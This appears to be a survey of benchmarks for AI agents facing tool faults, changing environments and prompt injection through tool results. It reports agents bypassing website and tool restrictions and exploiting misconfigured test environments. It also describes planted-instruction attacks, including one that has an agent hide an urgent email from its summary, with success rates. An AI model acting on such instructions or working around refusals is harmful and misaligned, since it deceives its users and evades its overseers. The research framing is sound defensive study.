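If a tool returns a wrong result without an error message, the scaffold's automatic retries do not start. As in a long outage, the agent has to notice the problem and decide whether to call the tool again, use a different one or stop. Most noise benchmarks report a success rate that does not show where in this process an agent went wrong. The ToolMaze benchmark, which Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, shows more because it controls both the type of fault and the available workarounds.

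### Tasks with a known way out

ToolMaze has 270 simulated tools, such as a weather lookup and a flight-booking service, and a record of which tools can replace which. To build a task, a language model combined some of these tools into a dependency graph, where each point is a tool call and each arrow leads to a later call that uses its output. The researchers used the graph and the list of replacements to work out every valid sequence of calls. A model then wrote the user's request. Another model tried to reconstruct the graph from the request alone, and the researchers kept the task only if that model succeeded.

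The result was 400 tasks, 100 at each of four levels of complexity. The last column of the table shows how often agents recovered when a tool was permanently down and returned an error message. Each figure in that column is the average of nine models' published scores.

| Level | Way around a broken tool | Average path length (calls) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | None, so the agent should stop and report | 5.3 | 12 |
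| C2 | A single tool, or several that together do the same job | 5.8 | 57 |
| C3 | A different chain of tools | 6.7 | 23 |
| C4 | Several replaceable parts in one long task | 11.0 | 23 |

Agents recovered from more than half of these faults at C2, but from less than a quarter when the workaround was more complicated. They did worst when there was no workaround and they only had to stop. The prompt may partly explain this, because it told agents to complete every part of the request and did not mention stopping.

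Each task has five versions, one with working tools and four with faults that are either explicit or implicit and either transient or permanent. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent cannot avoid it by luck. The others keep working, so any alternative built into the task remains available.

### Recovery rate and recovery cost

The recovery rate is the share of fault-exposed runs in which the agent responds correctly. A correct response can be to retry after a transient fault, take another valid path, or stop if none exists. An agent can recover from the fault and still fail the task later, so the researchers report task success separately.

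Recovery cost measures wasted effort:

cost = 1 − *s* × *m* / max(*c*, *m*)

Here *c* is the number of tool calls the agent makes from the first faulty response to the end of the task, *m* is the fewest calls that would have been enough, and *s* is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. If four calls are needed and the agent solves the task with eight, the cost is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The cost would be 0 with four calls, and it is always 1 if the agent fails the task.

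The average costs can be misleading because a run that never reaches the fault is given a cost of zero. On C1 tasks with implicit permanent faults, Qwen3.5-35B had an average cost of 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.92, although they solved only 1% and 3% of the tasks. The published figures imply that 22 of Qwen's 100 runs ended before reaching the fault. This also affects the overall ranking, which combines success, recovery and cost. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B ranks above Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though it solved 22% of all test cases and Claude solved 33%.

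### Noticing the fault

GPT-5.5 solved 70% of tasks with working tools and 67% with explicit transient faults. Its success rate fell to about 17% with implicit transient faults and 14% with implicit permanent faults. It could evidently retry a tool after an error message, but it seldom dealt with a wrong value.

Zhu and colleagues also tested all nine models with a prompt that warned of faults. The models recovered from an average of 81% of explicit transient faults, but only 28% of implicit transient ones. Calling the tool again would have fixed either kind, so most of the gap probably comes from agents not noticing the fault or not acting on it. Agents recovered from an average of 38% of explicit permanent faults, even though an error message made these easy to notice, so they also had trouble choosing the right response. They recovered from about 18% of faults that were both implicit and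 permanent.

Larger models did not seem to recover much better. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a success rate 17.9 percentage points higher on clean tasks, but a recovery rate only 4.9 points higher. The researchers conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that may need its own training.

Six models from four developers are weak evidence for such a trend. Qwen3.5-397B is about eleven times as large as Qwen3.5-35B, from the same family, but with the standard prompt it solved 0.5 points more of the clean tasks and its recovery rate was 0.1 points higher. In the second set of runs, which used the warning for faults, the differences were 6.5 and 3.2 points. Much of the overall trend may therefore come from differences between developers rather than size.

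### What a warning changes

The warning was that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that other combinations of tools might do the same job. It included instructions to check whether fields were present and values were reasonable, and to stop and report any step that no available tool could complete. The table shows success rates without and with the warning, rounded to whole percentages.

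| Model | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Implicit transient | Implicit permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 → 66 | 33 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 9 → 17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 → 49 | 19 → 24 | 3 → 10 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |

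If a model does much better after a few sentences of warning are added to its prompt, it already had the ability but did not use it by default. This was almost entirely the problem for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on explicit transient faults. With the warning, it solved 75.5% of these tasks, close to the 77% it solved with working tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.75% to 43.25% on implicit transient faults, so it could spot many bad values when told to look for them. MiniMax-M2.7 did not improve on implicit transient faults at all. It may lack the ability or need a different prompt.

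The warning also helped GPT-5.5 a lot on some tasks, raising its success rate from 7% to 59% on C3 tasks with implicit transient faults. But it may have made GPT-5.5 too ready to give up. With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered in 86% of exposed runs on C1 tasks with explicit permanent faults, where stopping was correct. On C3 tasks with the same kind of fault, where another path was available, its recovery rate fell from 11% to 5%.

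Zhang and colleagues' warning raised scores by less than six points, probably because their agents had little else to rely on after rejecting a search result. In ToolMaze, by contrast, agents can often get the correct value by retrying once or taking one alternative route.

A standing warning might also make agents doubt good results. ToolMaze does not settle this, because it gives conflicting descriptions of whether the warning was present in the second set of runs with working tools. Success in those runs differed by at most 3.5 points from the first set.

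### Could the agents have noticed?

The appendix gives the model that wrote the corrupted values a "golden rule": common sense or basic logic must be enough to detect the corruption, without outside checks. This matters because low recovery from implicit faults would be weak evidence about the agents' judgement if the values had looked plausible. The suggested examples include a negative price, Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, a total of ten items beside a list of two, and a record last updated before it was created.

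The researchers clearly meant the errors to be recognisable, but they report no check by human readers. The instructions also call for errors that are both obvious and realistic, and these aims can conflict. One suggested value, −50°C in a city, can occur in a Siberian winter. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered from 55% of implicit transient faults with the warning, so a large share were probably recognisable, at least to that model. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the benchmark's tasks, which may have given them an advantage.

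Some agents noticed that data were corrupted but carried on. In one of the paper's case studies, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data, and there was no other way to complete the task. The agent that failed recognised that the data were wrong but still called the next tool.

### Retry, switch or stop

In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Amazon added faults to existing benchmarks, mostly of customer service. They built the framework for both testing and training, with three scenarios. In the first, the original tools stay usable and retrying can work. In the second, one path is blocked for the whole task and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, every path is blocked and the agent should hand the problem to a person. Random faults also affect 40% of calls to unblocked tools, with at most five faults per task and no more than two in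 a row from the same tool.

The researchers tested seven open-weight models on ten sets of tasks, which gives 70 combinations. Scores fell in 69 of them, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. In the other, Qwen3-8B's score rose slightly, but that set had only 50 airline tasks and the rise could be due to chance. GLM-4.7's score fell from 89.5% to 68.4% on telecom support and from 77.5% to 38.5% on a test of function calls over several turns.

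A 40% fault rate is deliberately severe, but lower rates also reduced the number of tasks passed. Qwen3-4B passed 64.3% of 402 retail tasks when its tools worked, 53.2% when 5% of calls were faulty, 49.0% when 10% were and 21.6% when 40% were.

Qwen3-4B seems to have given up early when tools failed. It averaged 11.9 steps on clean tasks but 10.3 when tools failed, although recovery normally takes extra steps. In one example, its first customer lookup returned garbled text, and it immediately transferred the customer to a human agent instead of looking up the account by email address.

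Chen and colleagues tried a more detailed prompt, which they call Bayesian Tool Memory. It lists which tools can replace others, rules for retrying and switching, and estimates of how often tasks still succeeded after each type of error with each tool. It raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate on the faulty retail tasks from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining the model.

Most of the benefit came from the practical instructions, which were the rules and the list of replacements. On a larger set of tasks, these raised the score by 10.5 points with the estimates held fixed, while the estimates alone raised it by 1.7. That fits Yang and colleagues' finding that agents barely used a reliability score attached to a search result. An agent seems to benefit more from knowing which tool to try next than from being given a probability.

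The published success rates cover only tasks that the agent could still complete, because the underlying benchmarks give no credit for stopping when every path is blocked. ToolMaze does, and its C1 results suggest that stopping is one of the hardest responses for agents to get right.

### Why the benchmarks rank faults differently

ToolMaze found that implicit faults did the most harm, while AgentNoiseBench found that execution failures did. Bench2Robust's results look more like AgentNoiseBench's. Without the added prompt, Qwen3-4B passed 6.2% of tasks with server errors, 12.4% with timeouts and 33.8% with factual errors.

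The tests differ in what an agent loses when a fault occurs. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an explicit error does not run, whereas a call with a silent fault runs but returns a wrong reply. With a silent fault, an order cancellation therefore goes through even if the reply gives the wrong refund, and the agent may complete the task without noticing. The factual errors also change values by only 10% to 25%, which may not affect what the agent has to do. *AgentNoiseBench* has a similar imbalance.

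ToolMaze makes silent faults more damaging, because its instructions require changes to values that later tools need. It also makes some explicit faults mild, since a transient error disappears on the next call. However, permanent explicit faults cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 77% to 27% with the standard prompt. Silent faults seem harder to notice, but an explicit failure can still do more harm if it takes away more of what the agent needs.

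### When the right response is to stop

A fault occurs when a service cannot do something it is supposed to do, while a refusal means the service works but its owner does not allow the request. If a hotel supplier's server is down, an agent can reasonably try another supplier. But if a company's booking system rejects a hotel because it is not on the approved list, booking the same hotel elsewhere would bypass a deliberate rule.

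Neither benchmark separates these cases. ToolMaze uses twelve messages for explicit permanent faults, and six of them concern permission, payment or legal limits, including "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons". If the task has another path, the agent scores by taking it and fails if it stops to consult the user.

Using another tool is sometimes fine even after a refusal. Every alternative in ToolMaze is a tool that the agent is allowed to use, and an expired licence for one weather service is no reason to avoid another. But a suspended account or a legal restriction may apply to the request itself, whichever tool the agent uses, and the scoring treats all of these messages alike.

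Bench2Robust also includes authorization errors among its nine fault types. Its added prompt tells the agent to retry a failed tool at least once, and to transfer the customer only after exhausting retries and alternatives. The prompt raised Qwen3-4B's success rate on tasks with authorization errors from 13.5% to 25.9%. Persisting makes sense in the simulation, where these errors occur at random, but on a real server such an error often means that the agent lacks permission, and the message may not explain why.

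Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice. In several cases, Claude worked around restrictions on real websites instead of stopping. It accessed data that required a token or a fee, bypassed the limits of its own web-fetching tool, and in some cases used a software flaw to run commands on a server. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed earlier.

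A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), adds that the agents had been solving problems that involved finding resources online. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. It also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

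An agent can also mistake an opening left by accident for a permitted workaround. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations in which models had made use of misconfigured test environments, although no outside system was compromised. The company has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

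None of this shows that recovery benchmarks, or training on similar tasks, caused Claude's behaviour. But a high score on these benchmarks cannot show that an agent respects refusals, because an agent that always looks for another route can also score well. A better test would use pairs of tasks with the same goal and the same alternative tool. In one task the original tool would be down, and in the other its owner would have forbidden the action, whichever tool is used. An agent that always reroutes, or one that always stops, would pass only one task in each pair.

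## What happens when the environment changes during the task?

A correct tool result can become false before the agent acts on it, as happened when another guest took the Lisbon hotel room while the agent waited for the traveller's approval.

If somebody else could take a room after the agent looks it up, the agent has to check again as close to the booking as it can. Repeating the lookup straight away can get past a temporary fault, but it doesn't help here because the first answer was right, and a second supplier would have confirmed it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute that somebody else takes the room. Half an hour after a correct lookup, the chance that it is still free is 0.98³⁰, or 55%. If the agent repeats the lookup after one minute and then waits another 29, a second "free" raises that chance only to 56%. If it repeats the lookup one minute before booking, the same answer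 raises it to 98%.

### How an agent finds out

In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of exogenous events, which are changes that the agent does not cause. The user may revise the request, for instance by cancelling a trip. The environment may change, as when fewer rooms are left or a service goes down. New outside information, such as a typhoon warning for the destination, may also affect the plan.

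They also classify events by what the agent can see. A loud event comes with a notice, such as a message from the hotel that the room is no longer available. The agent gets no notice of a silent event and can discover it only by using its tools again. With a partly visible event, the agent learns some of what has changed and has to investigate the rest. For example, the hotel might write that its availability has changed without listing the rooms that are left.

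A loud event tests whether an agent can revise its plan. An agent that revises its plans well may still miss a silent event, because nothing prompts it to check for a change.

### A simulated phone with its own clock

In most benchmarks, the environment doesn't change while the agent is thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built at Meta, lets simulated time pass while the model writes its response. The environment resembles a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service, filled with an invented person's data. The agent has 101 tools for using the apps. A friend may answer an email before the agent has decided on its next step.

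In *SCLATE* (2026), events start either at a set time or when something happens in the simulated world. For example, a friend's reply might arrive a fixed time after the agent's message. Before each step, the scaffold adds notices of new events to the model's input. By default it includes high-priority events and leaves out low-priority ones, so the agent is probably notified of most changes that matter.

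People wrote the 800 main scenarios, which fall into five categories:

- Search tasks require many lookups, for instance to find the city where most of the user's friends live.
- Execution tasks require a long series of changes, such as updating the ages of many contacts.
- Ambiguity tasks contain impossible, contradictory or unclear requests, and the agent should ask for clarification.
- Adaptability tasks change along the way. An agent might arrange to view a property with a friend, then have to update the calendar when she suggests another time.
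- Time tasks require the agent to act at the right moment.

A program called a verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. It checks only actions that change something, so the agent can look things up freely. The agent must take all the required actions, with the right details, in a workable order and within any time limits. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging the runs on its own.

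The verifier checks actions as well as the outcome, so it can catch an agent that destroys something and then repairs it, as Froger and colleagues point out in their conference slides. This strictness can also be unfair. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark into ten languages and found that the verifier failed some agents that had made a harmless mistake and corrected it. This matters in a changing environment, where an agent may act too early, then notice and correct the mistake.

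The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt. Froger and colleagues tested the first three models, and Yang and colleagues published the scores of the other three in October 2026.

| Model | Search | Execution | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 60.6 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 |
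| GPT-5, high reasoning | 79.6 | 69.2 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 56.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8 | 78.6 | 40.6 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.2 | 79.4 | 46.9 | 55.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-5.5 has nearly solved the search tasks, and it scores about 15 points higher than GPT-5 on Adaptability. The 24-point gap between its Execution and Adaptability scores only roughly indicates how much changes hurt performance, because the two categories contain different tasks. In Froger and colleagues' examples, the user mentions the possible change in advance ("If she replies to suggest another property or time"), so the agent knows what to watch for. Unmentioned changes would probably be harder to handle.

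In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 75.6% of the English Adaptability tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 58.8%. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table. As of June 2026, the latest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was from September 2025. There seem to be no published Gaia2 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

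### Acting on time

In one Time task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is supposed to order a cab. If nobody has responded after three minutes, it has to order one itself. The agent must watch for replies while it waits and then act at the right time.

Long reasoning makes it harder for agents to act on time. As GPT-5's reasoning setting rose from minimal to low to high, its Execution score rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but its Time score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0%. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models generated their responses, GPT-5's Time score with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

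So GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks because it was too slow, but it failed the other two thirds even when thinking took no time. Some Time tasks require several actions at almost the same moment, and the scaffold allowed only one tool call per step, which may explain some of these failures.

Late delivery of events is an unlikely cause. When *SCLATE* checked 50 Time and Adaptability scenarios, every scheduled event arrived within two seconds of its planned time. The tasks can also be solved, since *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that the reference solutions pass in all 800 scenarios, although these solutions are ready-made lists of actions that involve no thinking time.

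A Time score therefore reflects the speed of the model and its servers as well as the agent's judgement. GPT-5.5's score of 4.4% does not show whether the model understood the deadlines and missed them, or mistimed its actions for other reasons. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should reason briefly when a step is urgent and at length only when they have time.

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports some higher scores, using 128 Gaia2 scenarios, 32 of them Time tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved eight of the Time tasks (25.0%) in an ordinary ReAct loop and twelve (37.5%) when a coordinating agent divided the work among sub-agents that could pause and request new instructions or tools. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 28.1% either way. Both models are built to respond quickly, which may have helped, but the subset and set-up differ too much for a direct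 comparison with GPT-5.5.

### Turning a static test into a changing one

Writing scenarios like Gaia2's by hand is slow. DynaWeave starts from existing tasks in which only the agent's actions change the environment, and automatically adds events that the agent doesn't cause.

A language model reads the task and proposes events that could plausibly affect it, drawing on the three sources above. It then specifies what each event changes, what triggers it and how much the agent can see. Automatic checks and a separate review remove events that cannot run, are implausible or make no difference. The model then combines compatible events and records which must come first, such as a service failing before it can recover.

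An event can start in three ways. It may follow an action, so that another guest reserves a room just after the agent has found it available. It may happen by chance, with a set probability at each step and a fixed random seed that makes the run repeatable. Or it may depend on a simulated clock:

*c*ₖ₊₁ = *c*ₖ + *d*(*a*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the time before the agent's tool call *a*ₖ, and *d*(*a*ₖ) is the fixed duration assigned to that call. Once its scheduled time has passed, the event happens at the first step where its other conditions hold.

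DynaWeave's clock moves only when the agent uses a tool, whereas Gaia2's also moves while the model thinks. This makes DynaWeave's runs easier to reproduce, but its scenarios don't penalize slow thinking. Each event also happens at most once, so one fresh lookup afterward is enough to catch it. In reality, events can repeat. For example, a hotel room that has sold could become free again and then sell a second time.

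The grading has to change with the task. Suppose the user asks for a meeting at 15:30 and later moves it to 16:00. DynaWeave changes the expected time to 16:00 and keeps every other requirement, such as the right room or guests. It revises the time check because the original would reject a correct booking at 16:00, while deleting it would let the agent book any time. It makes this revision only if the user makes the change during the run.

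If the meeting room becomes unavailable, by contrast, the benchmark still checks for a 15:30 meeting. The agent may need another room, but the user has not agreed to another time. Without this distinction, a benchmark could reward agents for quietly changing the user's request whenever the original plan became difficult.

Before accepting the revised checks, DynaWeave confirms that they give the same results as the originals when no event occurs. In a stricter test, it confirms that the new checks reject a solution to the old task and accept an adapted one. This guards against events that don't really change the task. The test is still weaker evidence than Gaia2's comparison with human labels, because two sample solutions cannot cover all the ways an agent might adapt.

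### What training on these tasks achieved

Yang and colleagues used DynaWeave to create 2,095 scenarios with 3,414 events. Qwen3.5-35B solved them, and the researchers trained three smaller Qwen3.5 models to imitate its 2,095 successful trajectories.

The researchers tested the results on Gaia2, ToolMaze and CostBench. CostBench is a travel-planning benchmark in which each tool has a price. During a task, the prices, the user's preferences or the available tools may change, and the agent has to find a new plan without overspending. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after training.

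| Model | CostBench | Gaia2, average | ToolMaze, implicit transient | ToolMaze, implicit permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.00 → 70.34 | 0.4 → 1.3 | 5.75 → 7.00 | 4.25 → 9.50 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.41 → 90.81 | 3.3 → 5.0 | 9.00 → 8.50 | 6.75 → 11.50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.76 → 92.39 | 4.6 → 8.5 | 7.50 → 14.75 | 10.00 → 10.25 |

Much of the smallest model's large gain on CostBench may come from learning basic tool use. After training, the share of its tool calls that were invalid fell from 19.81% to 0.16%, and it solved 53.25% of ToolMaze's fault-free tasks, up from 42.50%. Training a second copy on the original, unchanging tasks would show how much the events contributed.

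Some evidence suggests that the kinds of change in the training data matter. The researchers trained the 4B model on several sets of 1,048 trajectories. Without training, it completed 72.41% of CostBench tasks. This rose to 87.08% after training on all three sources of change, but fell to 50.39% when the set left out changes to the user's request. The sets may also have differed in their underlying tasks, so the missing changes may not explain the whole gap.

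Gains on silent corruption were small and uneven. The 9B model improved on transient cases but hardly at all on permanent ones, while the 4B model did the opposite. On Gaia2's Time tasks, the 9B model went from 0.0% to 1.0% and the other two models stayed at zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the training scenarios may have lacked these kinds of change. A likely reason for the Time results is that the simulated clock didn't advance while the models were thinking during training.

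CostBench also leaves stronger models little room to improve. GPT-5.5 completed 95.01% of its tasks with no excess cost, but solved 55.0% of Gaia2's Adaptability tasks. An agent that copes with changing prices and tools may still struggle with changing appointments. An agent can also complete most tasks but do so wastefully. GPT-4o completed 90.29% of the CostBench tasks, but its measure of excess cost was 1.179, compared with 0.140 for the trained 9B model.

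### When to look again

Checking the environment again uses resources, so an agent has to decide when it is worthwhile. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) studied this with a grid game that combines several kinds of uncertainty. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only a 5 × 5 window around itself, and up to a fifth of what it sees may be wrong. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden cells.

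Every 25 steps, the game's "weather" can also change how reliably moves work and how fast energy drains. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another place, and at step 100 the agent's actions become less reliable or use more resources. A log records notable events, but the agent has to work out the new rules for itself.

Gemini 3 Pro won 50% of its 50 games on a 6 × 6 grid, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each won 48%, and GPT-5 mini won 34%. On a 10 × 10 grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38%, Gemini 3 Flash 32%, GPT-5 mini 30% and GPT-5.2 26%. Qwen3-235B won one of 150 games across three grid sizes. With 50 games, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the order of the best models is uncertain.

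These scores show that the game is hard, but they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from change, because the main results include no matching games with fixed rules. A typical win also came before the agent's own abilities changed at step 100, since the four stronger models' successful games took an average of 23 to 43 steps on the smallest grid and 42 to 85 on the largest.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one kind of disturbance at a time and found that some unexpectedly helped. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because this helped it explore. But each setting had only five games, so a single win changes the score by 20 points, and chance could explain many of these results.

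The four stronger models paid for extra information mostly in the first few steps and then hardly at all, although the world kept changing. Early information goes out of date in such a world, as it does in the hotel example, so this strategy is better suited to a fixed map, which needs exploring only once.

One alternative is to check at fixed intervals. Feng and colleagues tested this by randomly removing tools from sub-agents during a task. In some versions, the coordinating agent intervened every 5, 10 or 20 steps. Shorter intervals improved recovery but cost more. On full Gaia2 tasks, shorter intervals also helped with Adaptability but could lower overall success by interrupting the work. When sub-agents could instead ask for help whenever they needed it, they recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

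This worked partly because a missing tool is easy to notice. A sub-agent has no similar reason to ask for help when a hotel room sells out without any notice. For changes like this, a sensible rule is to check again just before any action that is hard to undo, which needs far fewer lookups than checking every few steps.

### Tools that change between versions

Developers can also update an agent's tools between tasks. In Kraishan's study of public tool servers, about half of those with more than one version had changed what they advertised. An agent that remembers the old version may then rely on outdated information.

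Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, tested this in a simulated online shop with 51 tools. They built 50 series of versions of the shop, each with three updates. The first update adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The second adds shortcuts, such as one tool that retrieves a customer's whole purchase history. The third removes or disables some tools. The table shows the average percentage of a task's stages that agents completed.

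| Model | Original | Capability added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 65 | 77 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53 | 52 | 49 | 46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59 | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 57 | 54 | 45 |

Four of the five models did worse after the removals than in the original shop. GPT-5 made an average of 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. The shortcuts helped three models and hurt two.

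Li and colleagues present these comparisons as a way to isolate the effect of each update. But they generated new tasks for every version, so some of the differences may come from task difficulty. An agent that starts afresh in the new shop also has no old knowledge to mislead it, so its lower score may just mean that the remaining tools make the work harder.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of outdated knowledge more directly by giving agents either the full record of earlier interactions or a short summary of it. Most models then made fewer tool calls, but they completed no more of the task, and often less. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, made more calls and did better with either kind of memory. Claude Opus 4.5 improved with the full record but did worse with the summary. The researchers suggest that the summary turned details about the old tools into general advice that no longer applied.

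## How often do attackers succeed through tool results?

Unlike a server fault, an attacker can study how an agent behaves and keep rewriting a text until it works. The text may contain a planted instruction or a planted fact, which is a false claim meant for the agent to believe. In the Lisbon example, the sentence telling booking assistants to send the guest's passport details to a certain address was a planted instruction. If the hotel's owner had posted invented reviews that made a noisy room sound quiet, those would have been planted facts.

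On a standard set of attacks, planted instructions now almost always fail against the most robust models, but attackers who tailor their texts to a particular test still succeed. Researchers have studied planted facts less. In one large experiment, a single false article caused each of the four stronger models to lose most of its correct answers.

### Why a planted instruction can work

An instruction planted in a tool result can work because the model receives it as the same kind of text as the user's request, and the tags that separate the two don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently.

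An agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a tool result, because a user may ask it to follow an installation guide or deal with the requests in an email. It then has to decide which instructions belong to the task, and an attacker tries to make the planted instruction look like one of them.

An attacker only needs a place to write something the agent will read, not access to the user's account. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. Any agent that can read private data and take actions is exposed.

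### How researchers build a test

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, shows the basic design. It combines ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, with attacker goals, such as sending money to the wrong account. It puts the attacker's text in a tool result that the agent will read while working on the user's task. A program then checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

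The benchmark needs both scores because an agent that never opens an email is safe from attacks by email but of little use. An agent can also complete the user's task and the attacker's goal in the same run, so a good usefulness score doesn't show that it resisted the attack. InjecAgent, another benchmark from 2024, sorts attacks by their intended harm, such as a damaging action or the theft of private data.

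Fixed sets of attacks go out of date as developers train newer models to resist them and attackers find new attacks. Some researchers therefore pay people to attack current models.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a competition. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The published success rates cover 37 of them, leaving out four from a trial round.

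In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message. A program checked for the action, and a language model checked the final message for signs of it.

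The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, an attack success rate of 3.2%. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

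The concealment rule makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final message in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 met those conditions in 23.7% of the cases where it took the harmful action, so it took that action in about 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. In the cases that didn't meet the conditions, a user would have had some chance of noticing the harmful action, but only after the agent had taken it.

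Attacks succeeded most often against tool-calling agents, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer-use agents and 2.5% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may look more like the data used in safety training.

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a set of hard science questions had slightly lower attack success rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on those questions, yet their attack success rates differed by almost four percentage points.

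### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one chance, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But each rate is an average over all attempts, including beginners' failed experiments. An attacker who reuses texts that have already worked can succeed much more often.

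The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The attacks run on each of these models included some that had originally succeeded against it, which raises the figures somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, followed the planted instruction 16% of the time.

Attacks transferred mainly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit weaknesses that many models share. Participants could also adapt an attack text that had worked on one model to use on another, so the competition may have favoured attacks that transfer.

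One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore can't assume its agent is safe just because nobody has attacked that agent before.

Most models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. In a rerun on Kimi K2, 30% of attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it.

### Real accounts on a working computer

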